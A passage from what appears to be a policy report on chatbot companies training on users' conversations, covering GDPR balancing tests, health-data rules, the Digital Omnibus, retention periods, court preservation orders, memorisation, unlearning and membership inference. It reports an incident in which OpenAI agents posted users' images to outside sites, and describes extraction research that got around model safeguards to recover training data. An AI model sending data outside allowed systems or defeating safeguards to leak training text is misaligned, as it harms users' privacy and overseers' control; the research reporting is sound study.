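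The third part is the balancing test, in which the company weighs its interest against the effect on the people in the logs. The company may count benefits to users, such as better answers. The EDPB lists factors that may weigh against these benefits: the kind of data, the scale of the processing, the presence of children and the chance that a model will later reveal some of that data. It also mentions that mass collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves. Its example is public data on the web, but the concern seems at least as strong for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a frightening symptom.

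This balance depends heavily on what people reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, neither a sentence in a privacy policy nor full compliance with the GDPR's disclosure rules is enough to establish those expectations. The EDPB says regulators should look at the relationship between the user and the company, the nature of the service, the privacy settings, and whether the data change the service only for that user or for every customer. Grosse and Ebert's survey makes it hard to argue that most users expected training. In the German case against Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement might be a legitimate interest but thought it "doubtful" that it could outweigh users' rights at that scale, especially children's. That case concerned data Meta had gathered about people across other websites and apps, which is more surprising than keeping what someone types into a chatbot.

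The husband expects training even less. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people whose data it received from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says companies must read this exception strictly when they scrape the web, but it would almost certainly apply to chats, because a company would have to search private conversations for names to write to the people it found. The husband would get no notice, and the company would have to make up for this elsewhere in the balancing test.

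### Safeguards that tip the balance

A company that would otherwise lose the balancing test can add safeguards, provided they go beyond what the GDPR already demands. Several of the EDPB's examples would suit chat logs:

- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, which it considers particularly suitable for training language models
- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting the data and using them, so that people can object
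- offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts
- deleting data on request even where the law doesn't require it
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their details

The first measure would hide the husband's name but not his illness. A waiting period would help the woman if she read about training a week after her chat. Most chatbot companies already offer an opt-out switch, and many of the other measures would cost them little.

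When an opt-out counts as a safeguard, making it easier to refuse strengthens a company's legal case for using the data of everyone who doesn't refuse. But not opting out proves little if users don't know they can, so a regulator could ask what share of users know about the setting and what share have used it. If only 2% had opted out and surveys showed that most of the rest had never heard of the setting, the opt-out should count for little in the balancing test.

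A company with a clear notice at the chat window, good masking and a working opt-out would probably pass for an ordinary conversation about recipes or spreadsheets. It would be much less likely to pass for the woman's conversation, even if the GDPR had no special rule on health data.

### Objecting, and what "by default" means

Article 21 gives people a right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interest. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling reasons that override their interests. The GDPR lets people object without giving a reason only for direct marketing. The switch in a chatbot's settings is therefore more generous than Article 21, since users don't have to explain why they turned it off.

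Article 21 also contains a notice rule that is stronger than anything in US federal law on chat logs. The company must draw a user's attention to her right to object by the time it first communicates with her, clearly and separately from other information. A line halfway down a privacy policy would not meet this requirement. Using feedback buttons to override a refusal also looks legally doubtful. Once a user has objected, the company needs compelling reasons or a different legal basis to train on her chat. It might treat a thumbs-up as consent, but that consent can hardly be informed if nothing beside the button mentioned training.

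The result is an opt-out system that the company has to justify. If the woman does nothing and the company's assessment is sound, her chat can go into training, just as an American user's can.

Article 25 might seem to change this because it requires data protection by default, meaning that without any action by the user, a company may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. Privacy advocates could argue that a training switch must therefore be off by default, because the woman came for an answer and training isn't needed to give her one.

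The words "each specific purpose" weaken this argument. If training is a separate lawful purpose, the data necessary for it are also allowed by default. Article 25 limits how much data a company uses for a purpose, but doesn't clearly settle which purposes may begin without the user's action. The Irish regulator fined Instagram in 2022 and TikTok in 2023 partly over default settings, but those settings had made children's accounts or posts public. A separate sentence in Article 25 bars companies from opening personal data to an indefinite number of people by default. Training would breach that rule only if a model reproduced what it had learned, and might not breach it even then.

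### The ban on using health data

The GDPR is far stricter about some conversations. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other matters unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't on the list. To train on the woman's question, the company would need her explicit consent or would have to show that she had manifestly made the information public, and typing it into a private chat doesn't do that. To train on her husband's diagnosis, the company would need his explicit consent, which she can't give for him.

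Read strictly, this is an opt-in rule, and it could cover much more than obviously medical chats. As the EDPB recalls, the Court of Justice held in the German case against Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set even if it contains only one sensitive item. The Court also held in that case that the ban applies whether or not the company was trying to collect sensitive data. In 2024 it decided that orders for over-the-counter medicines from an online pharmacy are health data.

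ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that large-scale AI training would be permanently unlawful on a strict reading, because anyone who collects huge amounts of data inevitably collects sensitive details. This objection is stronger for text scraped from the web than for chats, because a chatbot company knows who its users are, can ask them for permission, and already runs classifiers over their conversations to look for prohibited use. It could use a similar classifier to exclude health conversations from training when users haven't agreed. The classifier would miss some, and the company would have to process the chats to sort them, but a serious attempt would put it in a much better legal position than training on everything.

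In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB did not analyze Article 9 and only reminded regulators that the ban exists. No regulator or court appears to have applied Article 9, the GDPR's strictest rule on this subject, to a company's training on private chats.

### When a trained model still contains personal data

If a trained model isn't anonymous, running it is a use of personal data, and people keep their rights over that data. The EDPB rejects the view that large language models are always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. If someone can extract that information by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model isn't anonymous. Hamburg's regulator had argued in a 2024 discussion paper that these models store no personal data, because their parameters hold statistical relations between fragments of words.

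A company that claims its model is anonymous has to show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant. It has to show the same for the likelihood that the model would reveal such data in response to queries, whether or not the user was seeking it. The EDPB requires both likelihoods to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average risk isn't enough. A model trained on 100 million people's chats would not count as anonymous if it reliably repeated one man's diagnosis.

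The assessment must cover people who obtain the model itself as well as those who use the chat window. A filter that blocks names in replies helps against queries but not against someone with a copy of the parameters. Tests show resistance only to the attacks the company tried. More convincing evidence would include careful selection and filtering of the training data and differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the model. A company that can't document its claim may be in breach for that reason alone.

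If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, make it erase part or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, order it to delete the model, much as the FTC has done by settlement. They may also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Where the model still holds personal data, the unlawful training can make its later use unlawful. But if the company then makes the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use. A company could therefore train without a legal basis, anonymise the model, pay a fine and keep using it, unless the regulator orders deletion for the original breach. That seems a weak deterrent, although proving that a large chatbot model is anonymous would be difficult.

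### Italy's annulled fine

Only one European regulator, the Italian Garante, has issued a final decision on how ChatGPT handled personal data around its launch. The Garante blocked the processing of Italian users' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. It lifted the block in April in return for a list of changes. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had informed people poorly.

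A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), written the next day, before the court's reasons were available, described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision but left open whether the court had questioned the size of the fine or the findings. The court published its reasons on 28 May, and PPC Land (2026) reports that they concern only jurisdiction, not the fine or the findings.

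Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with a main establishment in the EU answers to that country's regulator for cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still act on breaches completed before then. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already adopted its final decision. The court examined only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and didn't decide whether the training had a legal basis.

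Other regulators had passed their files to Dublin, and the Cross-Border Data Forum found that none had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026. Only 1.3% of all GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land. The Austrian privacy group noyb reports that by September 2025 Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, though many were under appeal.

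The Garante's 2023 block still changed the product. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, checked users' ages and let people opt out of training. Even the most forceful European intervention over chat data produced an opt-out, because the Garante had allowed OpenAI to rely on legitimate interest.

### Public posts and the Cologne ruling

The other prominent European disputes concerned posts that people had made public. In June 2024 Meta agreed with the Irish regulator to pause its plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram content. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection form, de-identification and output filters. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X stopped using the disputed data.

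A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop that restart, but the court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and saw no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. In the balancing test, it counted in Meta's favour that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta had announced its plans and removed direct identifiers, and that users could object or make their posts private. It acknowledged that the data would include sensitive details and information about third parties, but compared Meta to a search engine, for which the ban on processing sensitive data takes effect only when the affected person asks for removal.

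This was a provisional ruling in urgent proceedings. It helps chatbot companies because it shows how a court might apply the balancing test and how much weight an opt-out can carry. The court's other reasons apply poorly to chatbot conversations. The woman's question was never public, no search engine could find it, and she had no private setting to switch to because she already thought the chat was private. The comparison with search engines is weakest for a company that received the diagnosis in a one-to-one conversation and could have asked about it.

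### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to several digital laws that would settle the dispute over legal basis. Under a new Article 88c of the GDPR, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in training sets despite efforts to keep it out.

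The governments of the member states, which meet in the Council of the EU, at first opposed Article 88c. According to *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, an April 2026 report from the news agency Agence Europe, a compromise text rejected the article outright. This went further than the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor, who had accepted the idea in February on condition that legislators added safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the compromise of 21 May still left the article out.

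Ireland took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought the rule back as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it. The governments included the article in the negotiating position they adopted on 21 October (ST 14756/2026), which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

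| | GDPR now | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible, but legally disputed | Named in the law | Named in the law |
| Right to object | Only on personal grounds, and the company can override it | Unconditional | The existing Article 21 right, whichever legal basis the company uses |
| Health and other special data | Banned without an Article 9 exception | New exception for residual data, with safeguards | New exception for incidental, residual data only |

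According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), an analysis for software developers, the Council's text bars companies from deliberately collecting special categories of personal data. If a company finds any, it must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

This exception fits web scraping better than chat logs. A diagnosis that appears in a few of a billion web pages may well be incidental. When someone asks a chatbot about her symptoms, health data is central to the exchange, and a company that knows how often this happens can hardly call it incidental. Such a company would have good reason to filter out health chats before training. But a duty to delete what it finds gives a company a reason not to look hard, so the protection depends heavily on how much effort regulators demand.

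The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged, White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but added rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace identifiers. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't work out who the people are. Firms that handle data on a company's behalf, which should include most annotators, would stay under the GDPR. A separate developer that bought chat logs without account names might fall outside it if it couldn't identify anyone. That would be hard to guarantee with the woman's log, since the text describes her family.

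### The dispute over Article 88bis

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its main objection is that companies' commercial interests would generally override users' rights, with no need to ask anyone, and that this would extend to people who have never been customers and to chats typed long ago. It also argues that the references to existing duties add no protection, since those duties apply anyway, and that the Commission skipped a fundamental rights assessment. Max Schrems, who founded the group, expects the largest American companies to gain most because they already hold the most data.

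Some of this criticism overstates what the text does. Cornelißen points out that training would not become automatically lawful, because legitimate interest still requires a balancing test. Naming a legal basis also shouldn't remove purpose limitation, which would still matter for old chats. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes a more careful objection in *The Digital Omnibus*, warning that an AI-specific rule risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. That seems right, because a judge who reads in the GDPR that companies may train AI on the basis of legitimate interest will be slower to rule against a particular company.

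The change to the right to object may matter more to chatbot users, and it has received less attention. The Commission's version would have turned the opt-out switch that companies offer voluntarily into a legal right to object without giving reasons. If the Council's reference to Article 21 replaces this, companies could go back to asking users for reasons. They would have little incentive to do so because most people never touch the switch, but users would depend on their goodwill.

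Supporters say the change mostly writes into law what companies already do. ZTFR concluded that the Commission's version "clarifies, but it does not transform". Business groups make a broader argument about competitiveness. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's earlier retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. FEDMA's industry appeal *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) urged the Council not to sacrifice competitiveness to speed. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has argued that the GDPR raises European firms' data costs by about 20% compared with those of American firms.

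Legal certainty is the strongest of these arguments. Companies have trained on European data for years without knowing whether a court would accept their legal basis, and the Rome judgment did not settle the question. A clear rule would help small developers who can't afford years of litigation. Competitiveness is a weaker argument for chat logs, because the companies with the most conversations are American, and Article 88bis would apply to them too.

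Accounts of Germany's vote conflict. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. noyb wrote a day later that the Council had approved the position with Germany's support. Rudl's report is the better evidence because it names the three countries and gives the German government's reasons. Cornelißen reports the same vote, but relies on netzpolitik.org.

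Countries could vote against the package without opposing training on personal data. The reported German complaints concerned trade secrets, the lack of an impact assessment and how soon websites may repeat a cookie request. According to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), Austria objected over trade secrets and rules on switching cloud providers, and wanted easier use of non-personal data for AI. So noyb may be right that Germany favours the AI rule and wrong about Germany's final vote. Duffy's *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (2026), written for the campaign group LobbyControl, also describes Germany and Ireland as backing the technology companies' lobbying.

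The Council's text can't become law until the European Parliament agrees to it. In June 2026, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards for people's rights from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only then.

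## Retention, memorisation and deletion: what a later choice can still undo

Whichever right to object the EU settles on, its value to a chatbot user depends on when she uses it. A company can delete a stored log at any time, but deleting it after training doesn't undo the changes that training made to the model's parameters.

Suppose the woman with the numb hand asks her question on 1 March. The company copies the chat into a training dataset in April, trains a model on it in May and releases the model in July. If she deletes the chat in March, it never reaches the dataset. If she deletes it in April, the company can still take it out, provided it can tell which entry is hers. By June, deletion removes the log but not whatever the model learned from it. If she finds the opt-out switch in August, using it only keeps the old chat and her later ones out of future training. Companies don't publish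 these dates for individual chats, so she can't know how soon she would need to delete hers.

The company may also be unable to find her chat by the time she acts. Cutting the link between a chat and an account, as OpenAI does before training, protects her if someone steals the dataset, but it also makes her chat hard to find. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that under OpenAI's policy such content may stay in the training data even if she later asks for deletion. Under the GDPR, a company that can no longer identify someone in its data doesn't have to fulfil most of that person's requests, unless they supply details that make identification possible. The woman could supply the exact wording of her question, but only if she kept a copy before clearing the chat.

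### How long companies keep a chat log

The periods below come from the companies' help pages and from comparisons by Mireshghallah and Li and by Christakis.

| Chatbot | Ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies; chats needed for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, training off | 30 days in back-end systems | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats, up to two years; safety scores, up to seven; rated chats, up to five |
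| Claude, training on | Up to five years in back-end systems | Up to 30 days | The same exceptions |
| Gemini, Keep Activity on | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Up to two months, and up to six in encrypted backups | Chats that people have reviewed, up to three years |
| Gemini, Keep Activity off | Up to 72 hours | Not applicable, since the chat never enters the history | Feedback and the chats sent with it, up to three years |

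Anthropic keeps a user's conversations much longer if she agrees to their use in training, which leaves more time in which someone could steal, leak or demand them. When it introduced the five-year period, it said that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and that using consistent data throughout makes them more consistent. That is a good reason to keep training data for about two years, but a weaker reason to keep them for five. Anthropic also wants long records to train classifiers to detect misuse that may develop slowly. But it could keep long records from users who agree to that use and offer a shorter period to those who agree only to training. Christakis recommends separating history, retention and training, so that users don't have to accept one to get another.

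The five-year period is a maximum, because a user can end it sooner by deleting the conversation. By contrast, once a reviewer has read a Gemini conversation, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if she deletes her activity the next day. This is understandable, since a reviewer's labels are useless without the text they describe. But the user doesn't find out that a reviewer picked her chat, so she can't tell which of her deletions worked. Christakis suggests that, where feasible, companies notify users when they send a conversation to human review.

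Safety exceptions work in a similar way. If a classifier wrongly flags the woman's question about her husband's tablets, deleting the conversation won't remove the company's copy. Companies have good reasons to stop someone planning a crime from erasing the evidence. But classifier errors affect people whose innocent questions resemble dangerous ones, often questions about medicines, suicide or abuse.

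### Court orders in The New York Times v. OpenAI

A company that wants to delete chats may have to keep them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them. The newspaper and other publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT did so. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

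The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, on both free and paid consumer accounts. It also covered many of OpenAI's API customers, but not those whose agreements required OpenAI to store nothing. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Mireshghallah and Li concluded that deletion had become an option "only on paper", which was a fair description while the order lasted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company went back to its 30-day schedule, but it still had to keep logs it had preserved between April and September.

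A second dispute was over disclosure. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with details that identified users removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He thought users were protected well enough by the smaller sample, the de-identification and a court order restricting who could see the logs. He also distinguished users from people recorded on a secret wiretap, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

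The publishers needed some way to measure ChatGPT's output, and 20 million conversations are a small part of the tens of billions that OpenAI held. But the users weren't parties to the case, and their training settings made no difference because the logs were evidence. The effect of deleting a chat depended on the date. A user who deleted one in early 2024 had most likely removed it before the case could affect it, but by June 2025 deleting a chat only hid it from the user's own history.

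On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content in its training data and in ChatGPT's output. *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti sur son incapacité technique*, an article on a French technology site, puts the number of deleted records in the billions. These are one side's allegations, but they show the conflict a company faces, because the deletion a privacy regulator would want can look to an opponent in court like the destruction of evidence. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a full trial, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

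### Users' images on public websites

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. It had found 53 cases where an image a user had put into ChatGPT ended up on an image-hosting site (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links weren't publicly listed, so people would have needed the address to see an image. OpenAI had persuaded the hosting sites to remove most of the images and was still working on the rest.

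All the images came from users who had not opted out of training. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that OpenAI had stored them in anonymised form, but the company did not make clear whether they showed real people. Anonymising an image usually means cutting its link to an account. If the woman's photo of her husband's clinic letter had been among the 53, that step alone would have left his name and date of birth legible.

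Fifty-three images are very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though OpenAI expected its investigation to take months. The agents copied stored files, so the leak did not involve memorisation. Training on user data by default also carries a more ordinary risk, because data chosen for training enters extra systems where something can go wrong. Opting out would have kept a user's images out of this incident, but only if she had done so beforehand.

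### Extracting training text from a model

If a model has memorised a person's chat, it can expose her even after the company has deleted every stored copy. Researchers measure memorisation by extraction, which means getting a model to output text from its training data and checking that the two match.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from the version of ChatGPT then in use. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. To rule out coincidence, they counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) matched a large collection of web text they had assembled. ChatGPT had seemed to memorise little because its developers had trained it to answer questions rather than continue documents. An unusual kind of input stopped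 it from behaving this way, and it then produced training text about 150 times as often as in normal use. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

The researchers warned OpenAI before they published, and the particular weakness they found no longer exists. But they also found that training a model to behave well can hide memorised text without removing it, and that finding still holds. After the main training run, OpenAI trains its models further so that they repeat training data less often. This should make an ordinary user less likely to come across someone's details, but it offers weaker protection against a person who is trying to find them.

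Later tests on deployed models recovered far longer passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books from four commercial systems. The measure was the share of a book that the model reproduced nearly word for word in long passages. For the first Harry Potter novel the results were:

| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
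| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, but not those of the other two. All four models now have successors, and the gap between 4% and 96% suggests that developers' choices affect the result a great deal. Christakis cites this work as confirmation that memorisation is more than a theoretical concern. That is clearly right for books, but the work is much weaker evidence about private chats, because the internet contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, while a chat about a numb hand normally exists only once.

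### Repetition, rarity and private conversations

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, showed that larger models memorise more, and that models reproduce more when prompted with a longer piece of the original text. Somebody who knew the first half of the woman's message would therefore be more likely than a stranger to recover the second half.

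However, in an earlier study of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, Carlini and colleagues recovered some passages that occurred in only one training document.

Rare details pose a particular privacy risk because a model may memorise them. A model can produce "my left hand has been numb for two weeks" from general knowledge of how people describe symptoms, which reveals nothing about the woman. But it could link her husband's full name to multiple sclerosis and the month of March only if it had stored that combination. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) gives a theoretical reason why models store such things. When many kinds of example occur only once or twice, a learner has to memorise some of them to reach the best possible accuracy. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an outsider could tell that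 a given person's writing had been used to fine-tune a model. People whose writing was unusual or who contributed a large share of the data were the easiest to detect.

Both factors can apply to a chat log. Over several months the woman might return to her husband's illness in 20 conversations and paste in the same letter each time. Developers can remove exact duplicates of the letter, but that would leave 20 differently worded accounts of the same facts. The stage of training also matters, because a passage may appear once among trillions of tokens in the main training run, while supervised fine-tuning may go over a much smaller set of examples several times, which has an effect similar to repetition.

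The evidence on this later stage comes mostly from open models, whose developers publish the parameters and sometimes the data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered substantial amounts of the material used in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They compared texts by meaning as well as wording, and estimated that matching the wording alone would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they found. Their result weakens the reassurance that reinforcement learning trains a model only to answer a question, not to repeat it. However, the material they recovered came from curated sets of problems and instructions, many of them formulaic and similar to one another, so a single user's chat would probably be harder to recover.

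An older study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), had the opposite result. Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on hospital notes and then tried to recover which patient had which condition, but simple methods could not do so to any meaningful degree. BERT was tiny by current standards and was not built to write text, and they warned that better attacks might succeed.

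No outside team appears to have published an extraction test on private conversations that went into a commercial chatbot. Outsiders have no copy of the logs to compare the outputs with, so the companies would have to run the test themselves. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do it. A developer plants invented secrets, such as random numbers, in the training data, and later checks whether the model rates them as more likely than other numbers that were not in the data. Planting some secrets once and others ten times would show how quickly the risk grows with repetition. Christakis recommends that companies publish what they do to limit the reproduction of training data and how much risk remains.

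Without such figures, even a very low risk is hard to assess, because it depends on how many people ask. If *p* is the chance that one reply reveals a certain fact, the chance that at least one of *n* similar replies reveals it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, a single reply is almost certainly safe, but a million such replies give a 63% chance of at least one disclosure. Those replies would all have to answer questions close enough to bring up the husband, and hardly anyone asks about him. A stranger who saw his name beside a diagnosis would also have no way to know whether the model had memorised it or made it up. The danger is greater from someone who knows him and asks on purpose, such as a relative, employer or investigator, because that person can supply the context and check the answer.

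### Removing what a model has learned

Machine unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The only way to be sure is to retrain the model without that data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that when someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that saw their data. Large chatbots use a single model trained on all the data, so retraining to remove one person's chat would take about as much computation as the original training.

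Researchers therefore try to adjust the finished model. In one common method, the developer runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model is less likely to produce it, while continuing ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods of adjusting a model, using models with about 7 billion parameters that had learned Harry Potter books or news articles. Most methods reduced word-for-word repetition to some degree, but they often damaged the model's general abilities and handled successive removal requests poorly. All but one also left signs that could show an outsider that the text had been in the training data. This can happen when a method lowers the text's probability too far, because an unusually low probability for an ordinary passage reveals that somebody tried to remove it.

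Forgotten material can also come back when a model is compressed. Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer digits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's abilities. The treated models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after heavy compression. This probably happens because these methods change the parameters only slightly, so rounding undoes many of the changes.

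These experiments used fairly small models and usually targeted a whole book or a large set of articles. Removing one short chat could be easier, since the model probably learned less from it. It could also be harder to verify, because any influence too small to detect before removal can't be shown to have gone afterwards. If a company promised to unlearn a chat on request, neither it nor the user could check well whether the chat had been unlearned.

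Companies can instead filter what a model writes. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names, including that of the American law professor Jonathan Turley. Such a filter is quick and fairly reliable for a distinctive name, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and also blocks the names of other people who share it. It would not stop a reply that described the husband without naming him. Someone with a copy of the model could also run it without the filter, and the EDPB's anonymity test covers such people too.

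Deleting a chat after a model has trained on it is useful mainly because it keeps the chat out of the next model's training data, and chatbot companies replace their models often. The chat may still influence later models indirectly, because developers also train them on text that older models wrote. For an ordinary chat, this influence is probably negligible. The only remedy certain to remove it is an order to delete whole models, which the FTC has obtained in a few settlements.

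### Proving that a company trained on a chat

A user who suspects that a company broke its promise has to show that her chat was in the training data, and the company holds almost all the evidence. OpenAI's public disclosures confirm only that it trains on information from users in general, not whether it used a particular chat. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information that users provide among the sources of datasets that contain trillions of tokens.

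Membership inference is the main technical method for testing whether a model was trained on a particular text. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it trained on than to comparable text it didn't, so a tester measures that probability and judges whether it is high enough to suggest the text was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that such a test can't serve as proof.

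The argument concerns false positives. To convince a judge, the woman would have to show that a model never trained on her chat would be very unlikely to give the same result. She would need the same chatbot trained on the same data minus her chat, but she can't build it, and she doesn't know what the rest of the data were. Researchers often test the model on texts written after its training ended instead. Those differ from the suspected text in other ways, such as the events they mention, so a test may only be detecting the date. Her message might also score high because many people describe numb hands in much the same words.

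Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of proof. One is extraction of a passage so long and specific that chance can't explain it. The other is a planted random string. Suppose the woman picks a code at random from *N* equally likely codes and puts it in her chat. Later she ranks all *N* codes by how probable the model finds them. If the model never trained on her chat, the chance that her code lands among the top *k* is:

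*k* / *N*

With a million possible codes, the one she chose would rank first by luck once in a million tries. She can work this out without a second model because she chose the code at random herself.

She would struggle to carry out this test in practice. Consumer chatbots don't display the probabilities she needs, a privacy filter might remove the code, and a model might not learn a string that appeared only once in its training data. A negative result therefore wouldn't prove that her conversation was left out of training. She would also have to plant the code before she had any reason for suspicion.

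### The dispute over unpublished Copenhagen research

A dispute in autumn 2026 centred on this kind of uncertainty. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, had found an unusual pattern of repeats in viral DNA around a known enzyme, and compared it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had already found it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that he had worked on the system for four years, and that his team had not published the work but had discussed it with Claude.

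Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. The company denied it, telling The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them (The Irish Times, 2026, which reprinted the article as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the first claim covers every Claude model, it would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own terms, which since autumn 2025 have allowed training on consumer chats unless the user refuses. It could well be accurate for the models in this project or for the accounts that the Copenhagen team used.

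Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt (2026) in the CNN report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search to a greater extent than Anthropic had suggested.

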